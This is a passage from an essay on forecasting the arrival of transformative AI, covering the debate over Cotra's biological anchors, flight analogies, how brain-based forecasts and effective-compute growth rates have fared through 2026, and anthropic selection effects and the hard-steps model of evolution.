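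Yudkowsky's other argument for this is weaker. He estimates that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation. Jacob Cannell, another commenter, disputed this and argued that the brain's energy efficiency is near the limit for practical computers. Even if Yudkowsky is right, the brain could use more energy than necessary on each signal and still use close to the smallest number of signals that will do the job.

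The computation needed for AGI also depends on methods that nobody has invented yet. Cotra allowed for this by assuming that better algorithms halve the amount needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied that rate to past systems and did not find the results believable. It implies that researchers could have matched GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with methods from before 2017 and only about twice the computation. It also implies that they could have built a professional-level Go program with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

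Christiano, commenting on the dialogue, made a more precise comparison using chess. He compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern program. Modern algorithms would have cut the computing cost of winning that championship by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware by a factor of far more than 1,000, so hardware mattered more by this measure. But algorithms mattered far more for reaching the 2015 level of play, because the old ones basically could not reach it with any amount of computing power.

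This supports Yudkowsky on an important point. A steady halving time can describe how quickly the compute needed for an existing ability falls and still be a poor guide to an ability that no existing method can reach. Cotra had to apply her halving time to an ability that no existing method could reach.

### Upper bounds and known overestimates

Karnofsky replied that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. She had estimated the cost of one route to transformative AI, training a very large network. She argued that by the time anyone could afford that route, somebody would plausibly have taken it or found a cheaper one. A new method would then bring the date forward, but her estimate would still hold as a soft upper bound, a figure that is probably high enough.

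In the dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy makes a similar point, and Yudkowsky answers that a route gives an upper bound only if it works. He suspected that the design behind GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design probably would work, given decades of further innovation. (Language models have since gone well beyond GPT-4, though with training methods that came later.)

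Kosoy argued that a biological figure would be an upper bound if researchers always found the best algorithm for their computing power soon after they got it, and if they could find any algorithm that evolution could have found. They would then match the brain no later than when they had as much computation as biology used. But this reasoning works only for anchors that measure what biology used, such as the lifetime and evolution anchors. Cotra gave most of her weight to anchors based on training a network with the methods of 2020, and those methods might stop improving before they reach human ability.

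Yudkowsky also answered that forecasters should correct an estimate they know to be too high. People rarely lose technical knowledge, so the computation required by the most efficient known way to build a mind should keep falling. He suggested that in 1960 the most efficient known way might have been to rerun evolution, which he estimated would take 10^43 operations. Gradient descent then cut the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude. He saw no reason to think it would be the last such discovery, and he objected to Cotra treating overestimates and underestimates as equally likely.

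How much this matters depends on the size of the discovery. On Cotra's assumptions about algorithms and prices, the cost of a given result falls about fourfold every two and a half years. An additional discovery that cut the cost a hundredfold would bring the date forward by

$$2.5 \times \frac{\log 100}{\log 4} \approx 8\ \text{years}$$

Cotra's range of reasonable medians, 2040 to 2080, is wide enough to cover an error of that size. A discovery worth ten orders of magnitude would bring the date forward by about 40 years and make a 2020 forecast of 2050 useless.

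The imaginary Open Philanthropy sees a tension in Yudkowsky's position. If the route whose compute Cotra estimated might not work at all, her estimate could be too low, so he cannot also call it a predictable overestimate. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice to that" and splits his claim in two. He now says that the biological method provides very little information about dates and, separately, that his own view of AI leads him to expect AGI sooner than Cotra did.

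In 1988, Moravec used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict AGI in 2010. Yudkowsky thinks this estimate was higher than the computation a mind really needs. But correcting it downward would have produced an even earlier date and a larger error, because nobody yet knew how to build a mind with that much computation. A forecaster therefore can't use the general rule that more knowledge reduces the computation required to tell whether a particular date is too early or too late.

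Yudkowsky's point about known overestimates is correct, but Cotra had already weighed the chance of a route that needs less compute against possible delays, including those from testing or regulatory approval. His point counts against her median only if she misjudged that balance. Karnofsky said that if someone expects AGI soon for reasons unrelated to biology, the anchors give them no reason to change their mind.

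### What airplanes took from birds

Flight is the obvious test of whether a living example can show when an invention will arrive. *brains planes blimps and algorithms* recounts that the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds and used wind tunnels, gliders and simple models of lift to work out how wings hold birds up. They copied the wings but not the feathers, the flapping or the folding joint.

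Kokotajlo points out that a pessimist about powered flight in 1895 could have made a good case by noting that birds used energy more efficiently than any machine, or that they had better control in the air, which nobody understood. Airplanes turned out not to need a bird's efficiency. They did need control, but inventors achieved it soon enough that it did not delay powered flight for long. Someone who thinks AGI is far off because brains have some special property could similarly be wrong, either because AGI does not need that property or because researchers will soon achieve it.

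Birds and insects still outdo aircraft in some respects, depending on the measure, as a fuller set of figures from AI Impacts shows:

| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

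The albatross led on mass times distance until 2022, when AI Impacts added the Zephyr, a solar-powered aircraft that beats it by a factor of about fifty. Birds had appeared to have the advantage because of which aircraft the group had included. On distance alone, the monarch butterfly still beats the Zephyr by a factor of about 200. According to *flights of wonder*, a post about the 2020 results, a monarch can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry, not counting what it gets from the wind. AI Impacts calls the comparison weak evidence about the best that evolution or engineers could do, because it covers few flyers and none of them was purely optimised for either measure.

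Powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Kokotajlo takes this to mean that the decade of the first flight depended on engines, and that the Wright brothers' insights explain why they were the ones to make it. He argues that a more powerful engine makes it easier to find a design that flies, and that more computation should likewise make it easier to find a design for AGI. But power cannot replace every insight. His example was a very simple craft with an enormously powerful engine, which relied on a low centre of gravity to keep it steady, and he later added a note admitting that this would not work.

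The power-to-weight ratio was a good guide because birds and airplanes both have to hold up their own weight in the same air, and neither can keep flying without enough power for its weight. Using a lot of fuel only makes a flight shorter or more expensive. Nobody knows whether any general intelligence needs the brain's computing speed, as anything that flies needs enough power for its weight, or whether that speed is just what the brain's design happens to use. Kokotajlo regards flight as weak evidence that the speed is necessary, and would like to see a study of other inventions that had a model in nature.

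## How forecasts based on the brain have turned out

Forecasters have been publishing dates based on the brain's computing power since at least 1988, and a few of those dates have passed. Some of the forecasts are about hardware and others are about machines that can think, so they need different tests.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec projected that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain's speed before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Ten years later he raised his estimate of the brain's speed from 10^13 to 10^14 calculations per second and expected cheap machines of that speed in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a much higher estimate, 2 × 10^16, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He also predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversing with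 both.

In 2022, Cotra moved the median of her 2020 forecast from about 2050 to 2040, partly because she now thought AI able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative. In 2023, her colleague Tom Davidson extended her model to include AI speeding up its own development. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

| Forecast | Date | What the date refers to |
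|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | before 2010 | a $10 million supercomputer as fast as the brain |
| Moravec, 1998 | 2020s | cheap computers as fast as the brain |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | about 2020 | a $1,000 computer as fast as the brain |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2029 | a machine that passes the Turing test |
| Cotra, 2020 | about 2050 | even odds that someone can afford to train transformative AI |
| Cotra, 2022 | 2040 | even odds of transformative AI |
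| Davidson, 2023 | 2043 | even odds of AGI |

Moravec was right about the hardware. Supercomputers passed 10^13 calculations per second well before 2010, and by 2020 a single $10,000 chip, the V100, could do about 10^14. But the human-level AI he had expected by 2010 did not arrive. Kurzweil overestimated the hardware. At the V100's price, $1,000 bought about 10^13 calculations per second in 2020, roughly a thousandth of what he had predicted. Yet his date for a machine that can pass as a person is close to the dates many forecasters now give for AGI. If that date proves right, it will be mostly for reasons other than his hardware forecast.

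### The growth rate that was wrong

Cotra's median forecast of 2050 is still far off, so for now people can check only her model's inputs. In his February 2026 retrospective, Alexander writes that her median "no longer seems plausible" and forecasts now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He uses John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, in which Crox compared the model's assumptions with data from the research institute Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7.

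Alexander describes the model as having to cross twelve orders of magnitude. That is roughly the distance from GPT-3, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train, to the medium-horizon anchor at 3 × 10^34. The time needed is

$$\text{years} = \frac{12}{\log_{10}(\text{growth per year})}$$

which gives 21.6 years at 3.6 times a year and 11.7 years at 10.7 times. Counting from 2020, the first rate leads to about 2042 and the second to about 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow. From 2025 on, her assumptions about algorithms, prices and spending multiply to only about 2.5 times a year, and putting that rate into the same sum gives a date in the late 2040s.

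Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra assumed that better methods would make each unit of computation about 1.3 times as useful every year, while Epoch estimated 3.0. Correcting this number raises total growth from 3.6 to about 8.3 times a year and cuts the 21.6 years to 13. Her forecasts of prices and spending were much more accurate. Forecasters in a large tournament in 2022, two years after her report, greatly underestimated spending, and putting their numbers for hardware, spending and algorithms into her model would have moved its median to about 2090.

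Cotra had started from image recognition, where methods improved by a factor of about 1.7 each year, and then assumed a slower rate. Alexander points out that the score used to measure that improvement was easy to reach by then. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones.

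The rate of algorithmic progress is still uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates for language models, all of about a factor of three to four a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match an already achieved level of performance fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. One commenter objected that this result depends on a few models whose makers had used far more computation than they needed, which made later models look like a bigger improvement than they were.

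### A second correction

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch's numbers. That would mean the biological estimate of how much computation AGI needs was about right and only the growth rate was wrong. But Crox made two changes, and the first, using Epoch's growth rates, moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He used a rate of about 12 times a year, slightly different from Alexander's, in place of the 2.5 in the original interactive model.

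The second change was to the amount of computation required. Davidson had used a figure of 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, based on Cotra's work. Crox instead started from what existing AI could do. He guessed that late-2024 systems could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute it would take to reach 100%. This gave 2 × 10^32 FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude less. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox's "around 2030" is an average over faster and slower scenarios.

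Crox calls the second change more debatable, and the 2.5% figure is hard to check. Still, his 2030 date depends on discarding most of the biological estimate. Years earlier, Kokotajlo had said that Cotra's model also gave a median of about 2030 if he replaced her estimate of how much computation AGI needs with his own and kept all her other inputs.

So a forecaster can get from 2050 to the early 2030s by raising the growth rate, lowering the requirement, or both. Cotra's growth rate turned out to be too low. Her requirement has not been confirmed, and it was probably too high as well if AGI arrives before about 2030.

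### What Alexander and his critic conclude

Alexander thinks the forecast was very good apart from one number. Cotra assumed that AI would improve mainly through larger training runs, that progress would be smooth enough to measure in effective compute, and that it made sense to estimate the gap between current AI and AGI. He thinks all three assumptions have proved right. He accepts that she was overconfident, since her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out a likely cause, which was that the model used a fixed number for the rate of progress in algorithms and another for prices, when it should have used a range for each.

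Cotra's model put a 10% chance on someone being able to afford transformative AI by 2031. If it arrives by then, that would favor a rival forecast of 50% over the model's by a likelihood ratio of 5. This would be significant evidence against the model, but a single event that was given a 10% chance is not enough to discredit a method.

A critic on the forum LessWrong thinks the method itself was unsound. The critic argues that rough estimates work when each input is a guess that is probably within about a factor of two. Some guesses will be too high and others too low, so multiplying five of them usually gives an answer within a factor of five. But if one input has no connection to the truth, the final answer can be wrong by any amount, and averaging several such estimates only hides the problem. The critic imagines an economist whose forecast includes some chance that Christ's return will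 end the economy and some chance that aliens will multiply it, and who defends the forecast by saying the two cancel out. A prime minister given this forecast would have good reason to distrust the economist's other numbers too.

This comparison is unfair to the evolution anchor, which Cotra included as a high figure that would probably be enough, not as a likely event. But it does count against Alexander's defence that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, because if they do, a reasonable median is no evidence that any of the anchors was right.

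They also disagree about reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Yudkowsky had expected new methods to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks this had not happened as of 2026. He grants that reasoning models made AI improve faster at long tasks when they arrived in 2024, but considers the effect too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. The critic thinks reasoning models are exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, because GPT-5 was a large improvement on GPT-4 but probably took less than ten times as much computation to train, whereas earlier steps in the series had taken about a hundred times as much.

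Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 give the critic some support. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many tests of ability. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than o3 at predicting text but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning had therefore raised scores more than better text prediction did, and Cotra's 2020 model did not describe that kind of gain.

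But reasoning models are still very large neural networks trained by gradient descent, the approach Cotra had bet on and Yudkowsky had expected to stall. One could call the new method a new paradigm or say that there was more algorithmic progress than Cotra assumed, though the difference is largely one of wording. Yudkowsky was right that AGI would probably come before 2050, but he gave no date of his own, so nobody can score him as strictly as Cotra.

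### The anchors one by one

The anchors can be tested one at a time, because effective compute passes them in order. If effective compute goes well past an anchor and transformative AI has not arrived, that anchor was probably too low.

Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 calculations, against 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest run it knows of. Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, so comparing them with 2026 runs requires adjusting for six years of algorithmic improvement. At Epoch's rate of 3.0 times a year, that is a factor of 3^6, or about 730, so 10^27 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020.

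| Anchor | Median (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Largest 2026 run compared with it | Years to reach it at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 70 times above | passed |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 14 times below | 1 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 4,000 times below | 3.5 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 40,000 times below | 4.5 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 10^8 times below | 8 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^11 times below | 11 |

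Only the lifetime anchor has had a real test, and it looks too low. Its uncorrected figure is 10^24 FLOP, the computation a brain performs in one human lifetime. OpenAI passed that with GPT-3.5, which Bhatia puts at 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Going by Epoch's rate, developers passed the corrected median of 10^28 FLOP around the start of 2025. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5%, so its failure has little effect on her overall forecast.

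The next few years will test the anchors to which she gave most of her weight. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2027, it will have taken about 10^31 FLOP by this measure. The short-horizon anchor would then be almost exactly right, and the medium-horizon anchor, which Alexander finds most plausible, would be thousands of times too high. The medium-horizon anchor will be most accurate if transformative AI arrives in about 2031.

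Alexander considers the short-horizon anchor already ruled out, because AI can do tasks that take people seconds and is not yet AGI. But Cotra's horizon is how long feedback takes to arrive during training, not the length of the tasks a trained system can complete. A model can learn mostly from predicting the next word and still complete tasks that take a person hours. That would support Cotra's short horizon, though models now also learn from reinforcement learning on long tasks, where feedback arrives more slowly.

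All of these comparisons depend on the rate of algorithmic progress. At Cotra's rate of 1.3 times a year, the largest run of 2026 would amount to only 5 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute and would not have reached the lifetime anchor. At ten times a year, it would amount to 10^33 and be close to the genome anchor. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10^26 FLOP each. His colleague Jared Kaplan says that recent gains in ability have come mostly from better algorithms, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. If so, physical computation is a poor guide to how close anyone is to an anchor, and effective compute is mostly an estimate of how good the algorithms are.

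Network size may give a cleaner test. Cotra's central guess was that transformative AI would need about 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters at a time and have about eight times as many in all. That total, about 3.6 trillion, would be roughly 80 times smaller than Cotra's figure. If a network of that size is enough for AGI, the analogy with synapses will have been wrong regardless of the growth rate.

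### What forecasters use now

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, still uses effective compute but no longer bases its estimate of the amount required on the brain. Its model first relied on the nonprofit METR's measurements of time horizons, the lengths of software tasks that AI completes half the time. According to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, arguably because compute was also growing exponentially.

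Forecasters who extrapolate this trend still have to decide how long a task AI must manage before it can replace a company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they do not know the right length, or whether any finite length would be enough. Cotra had the same difficulty choosing a horizon. Lifland and his colleagues now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers, and they also use AI companies' revenue. For example, if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, a gain of 0.5, and that gain doubles every six months, programmers will be three times as fast in a year. Forecasters must extrapolate these measures too, but they can check them every few months, whereas nobody can observe how much computation AGI requires until it is built.

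In November 2026 the group moved its predicted dates much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, whose forecast for such an AI was the earliest in the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

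Their main reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI itself. From this they infer that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Several simple extrapolations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to fit that figure, gives a median of February 2027.

Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. The evaluators would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

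Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier, though not always by as much. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless developers act to slow down, though, he would be surprised if they had nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the group's *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August 2026, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November.

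## Whether our own existence biases the evidence from evolution

Natural selection has no foresight and never aimed at intelligence, yet it produced people. Engineers who do aim at intelligence should therefore be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom set this argument out in four steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution to produce.
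3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

Step 3 needs a separate reason to think engineers search well. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are much easier for people to produce than for evolution. But evolution had far larger populations and far more time.

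In a second version of the argument, engineers rerun evolution on a computer, relying on computing power instead of cleverness. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce the requirement by 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

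Both versions depend on step 2, which may be less safe than it looks. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in a billion planets with life. Every civilisation will still find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, because the other planets have nobody to notice that it didn't. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because nobody observes a world without observers. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* gives another example. Your ancestors survived at least five mass extinctions, although 99.9% of all species have died out, but it would be a mistake to infer that your descendants will be as lucky.

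Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it, so finding it here is good evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve. The same reasoning doesn't work for intelligence, because we could not have lived on a planet without it.

### Two ways to reason from the fact that you exist

Shulman and Bostrom compare the two leading ways to correct for the selection effect:

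- **The self-sampling assumption:** reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Philosophers call the group a reference class.
- **The self-indication assumption:** treat the fact that you exist as evidence for theories on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom combine this with self-sampling.

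Some invented numbers show how much the choice matters. Suppose a trillion planets have life, every civilisation has the same population, and you give even odds to two theories. On the "easy" theory, intelligence evolves on one in ten of these planets, and on the "hard" theory it evolves on one in a billion.

| | Easy (1 in 10) | Hard (1 in a billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with intelligent beings | 100 billion | 1,000 |
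| Share of intelligent beings who find that intelligence evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |
| Probability under self-sampling | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under self-indication | 99.999999% | 0.000001% |

Under self-sampling, your observation was certain on either theory, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Self-indication multiplies the odds of the easy theory by 100 million, because that theory implies 100 million times as many observers. Someone who ignored selection effects and treated Earth as a random planet with life would also multiply the odds by 100 million, since intelligence would appear on such a planet 100 million times as often if the easy theory were true.

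Shulman illustrates the case for self-indication with a radio show that flips a coin and calls one listener if it lands heads or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails much more likely. The comparison is imperfect because listeners who aren't called still exist and can notice that they weren't called, while people who never exist can't observe anything.

Self-indication also has conclusions that are hard to accept. In the example, someone using it would still favour the easy theory by a hundred to one even if biologists found evidence that favoured the hard theory by a million to one. Anyone using it who gives any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us also has to become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom think defenders of the assumption may accept such results here as they do elsewhere, but anyone who wants the biological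 evidence to count for more will look for another approach.

Self-sampling also has a weakness, since its answer depends on the reference class and there is no agreed way to choose one. If the class in the example included all animals, intelligent beings would make up a far smaller share of it on the hard theory than on the easy one, and self-sampling would favour the easy theory about as strongly as self-indication does.

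In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas defends taking the record of past disasters at face value in the related case of disasters that could end all life. Survivors will see fewer disasters in their past than the true rate would suggest. But their survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out. A similar argument about intelligence would have to treat our existence as evidence that intelligence evolves easily, and anyone who reasons by self-sampling over civilisations denies that it is.

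### Crows and octopuses

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same ability, counts as evidence on either assumption. The selection effect guarantees only that everything necessary for human intelligence evolved at least once, among our own ancestors, not that any of it evolved twice.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nonetheless have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they can remember, signal visually and use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split from our line about 100 million years ago, also use tools and have some sense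 of number.

If getting from the worm to this level took extraordinary luck, it should not have happened several times on one planet. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this stretch of evolution was probably not very hard, and they consider it the stretch most relevant to AI, since it is where brains became capable. But there are several ways in which luck could still be hidden:

- The worm already had neurons, which evolved only once. Neurons, or some unnoticed feature of how the worm's were organised, may have been a very lucky find that made all the later brains possible. Eyes are a warning here. They evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.
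- Octopus and crow brains may work in a way that cannot be extended to human-level intelligence, much as a chess program beats every human player and cannot be adapted to do much else.
- No other lineage reached human-level intelligence, so the step from crow to human could be as hard as one likes.

The lack of a second human-level species is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence is hard to evolve. People have driven many species extinct and now occupy the niche that another tool-making species would need. If the first intelligent species usually does this, most civilisations will see no other intelligent species on their planet, even if intelligence evolves easily.

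### What the timing shows

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of our arrival that most planets like Earth probably never produce intelligence. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for roughly another billion (Carter used a longer estimate), so intelligence appeared about four-fifths of the way through. Carter saw no reason why the time evolution typically takes to produce intelligence should match the lifetime of a star, so he thought it was probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared early, so it is probably much longer than a star's lifetime.

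Carter explained the long delay by hard steps. His paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as a necessary step that is "against the odds within the allowed time". The economist Robin Hanson compared hard steps to locks. Suppose people have an hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Some of the locks would normally take a minute or less, and others 10 or 100 hours. Anyone who spends too long on one lock runs out of time for the rest, so among the successes every hard lock takes about the same time, roughly a quarter of an hour, even if it would normally take a million years.

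The same reasoning gives the expected dates of hard steps in evolution. On planets where all the steps happen in time, their dates are spread like points thrown at random onto a line, and *n* such points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces that are equal on average. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the result for step *m* of *n*:

$$\text{average date of step } m = \frac{m}{n+1}\times \text{habitable lifetime}$$

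With four steps and a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years, the steps should occur, on average, about 1.1, 2.3, 3.4 and 4.6 billion years after the planet forms, leaving 1.1 billion habitable years after the last step. The last date is close to Earth's present age. Actual dates can differ a lot from these averages, so the fit to four steps is loose.

The time left over also limits how many hard steps there can have been. If all *n* steps happen within the habitable lifetime, the chance that they are complete by four-fifths of the way through is

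$$0.8^{n}$$

In the hard-steps model, the chance that the last improbable step towards human intelligence would occur with at least a fifth of Earth's habitable period left, as it seems to have done, is 21% for seven steps, about 1% for twenty and 2 in 10 billion for a hundred. So we can rule out that human intelligence depended on hundreds of such steps. Two steps are also unlikely to have come close together. Even with seven in all, the chance that another fell within the 6 million years before the last is under 1%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer that at most one has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

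But the model limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was. The dates would look the same whether a single step since the chimpanzee split had odds of one in ten or one in a trillion. The model also leaves out dead ends. Suppose most planets quickly evolve a kind of nervous system that can never support human-level intelligence and that crowds out better kinds. Human-level intelligence would then be rare, but the dates would be the same on the planets where it did appear.

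### Whether there were any hard steps

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Science Advances, 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues question whether any of the steps were hard. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. These are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest, so they fit Carter's model well.

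People regard these steps as improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for why a step might appear unique. Other lineages may have taken it and died out without a trace. For example, plants and algae descend from a cell that captured a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this event was unique, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing independently about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today could tell. The first lineage to take a step may also have prevented others from following, by filling the niche or changing the environment. Life itself may have done this by eventually filling the air with oxygen, in which the chemistry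 that first produced life probably could not have worked.

They also give a reason other than luck for our late arrival. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place, and the atmosphere did not reach that level reliably until about 400 million years ago. Human life was therefore impossible for the first 91% of Earth's history. Carter had written that it was hard to think of any reason for a long delay, but the slow build-up of oxygen is a good one.

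Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not disproved it. Still, their account considerably weakens Carter's argument. If the window for beings like us opened 400 million years ago and will close in about a billion years, we appeared less than a third of the way through it, which is not late. By the same arithmetic as before, the chance of being this early would be about 29% if one hard step was needed within the window and about 2% if three were. So their account is compatible with one hard step between early fish and people, but makes several unlikely.

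Watson accepts that the environment caused long delays and adds them to the hard-steps model. With 1.5 billion years of delay, the best fit falls from four hard steps to between two and three. He still counts the origin of humans as one of them, because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. He also regards the account without hard steps as defensible, and thinks telescope observations could distinguish the two. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, we should almost never find oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life on other planets. If there were no hard steps, such atmospheres should be common. Either result would show little about how hard it is to design a brain.

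More recently, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) conjectured in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that the genetic code and symbolic language were both hard steps, intrinsically difficult because a code and the means of interpreting it have to arise together. Cells use their genes to build the molecules that read genes, so neither could have come first in its present form. If the conjecture is right about language, humans had to get past a barrier that AI developers do not face, because language models train on text written by people who already have language.

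### What luck does to the evolution anchor

Cotra's evolution anchor counts the computation done by nervous systems on one planet. If evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in a billion, anyone rerunning it should expect to need about a billion attempts, which would raise the compute required from 10^41 to 10^50 FLOP.

A discussion on LessWrong, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, produced a way to reduce this penalty. When success depends on several hard steps in sequence, one long run is much better than many short ones, because a long run keeps the steps it has already completed. In the hard-steps model, the chance of completing *n* steps grows with the *n*th power of the time available, as long as it remains small. Doubling the length of a run with four steps makes success about 16 times as likely. To make up for odds of one in a billion, a run has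 to be longer by a factor of roughly

$$(10^{9})^{1/n}$$

| Hard steps | Extra computation | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a billion times | 10^50 |
| 2 | 30,000 times | 3 × 10^45 |
| 4 | 180 times | 2 × 10^43 |
| 7 | 20 times | 2 × 10^42 |

So for given overall odds of evolving intelligence, a single very hard step is the worst case for an engineer, and it is also the one the timing evidence cannot rule out. No one knows the overall odds either. The person who started the discussion pointed out that in an infinite universe they could be arbitrarily low, since intelligence would still evolve somewhere.

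One commenter in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* wondered whether the chance that evolution was lucky cancels out the chance that it was unlucky, leaving the estimate more uncertain but no higher. The selection effect is a reason to doubt this, because planets where evolution was too unlucky have no one to make estimates. Observers will therefore tend to see the evolutionary record of a lucky planet.

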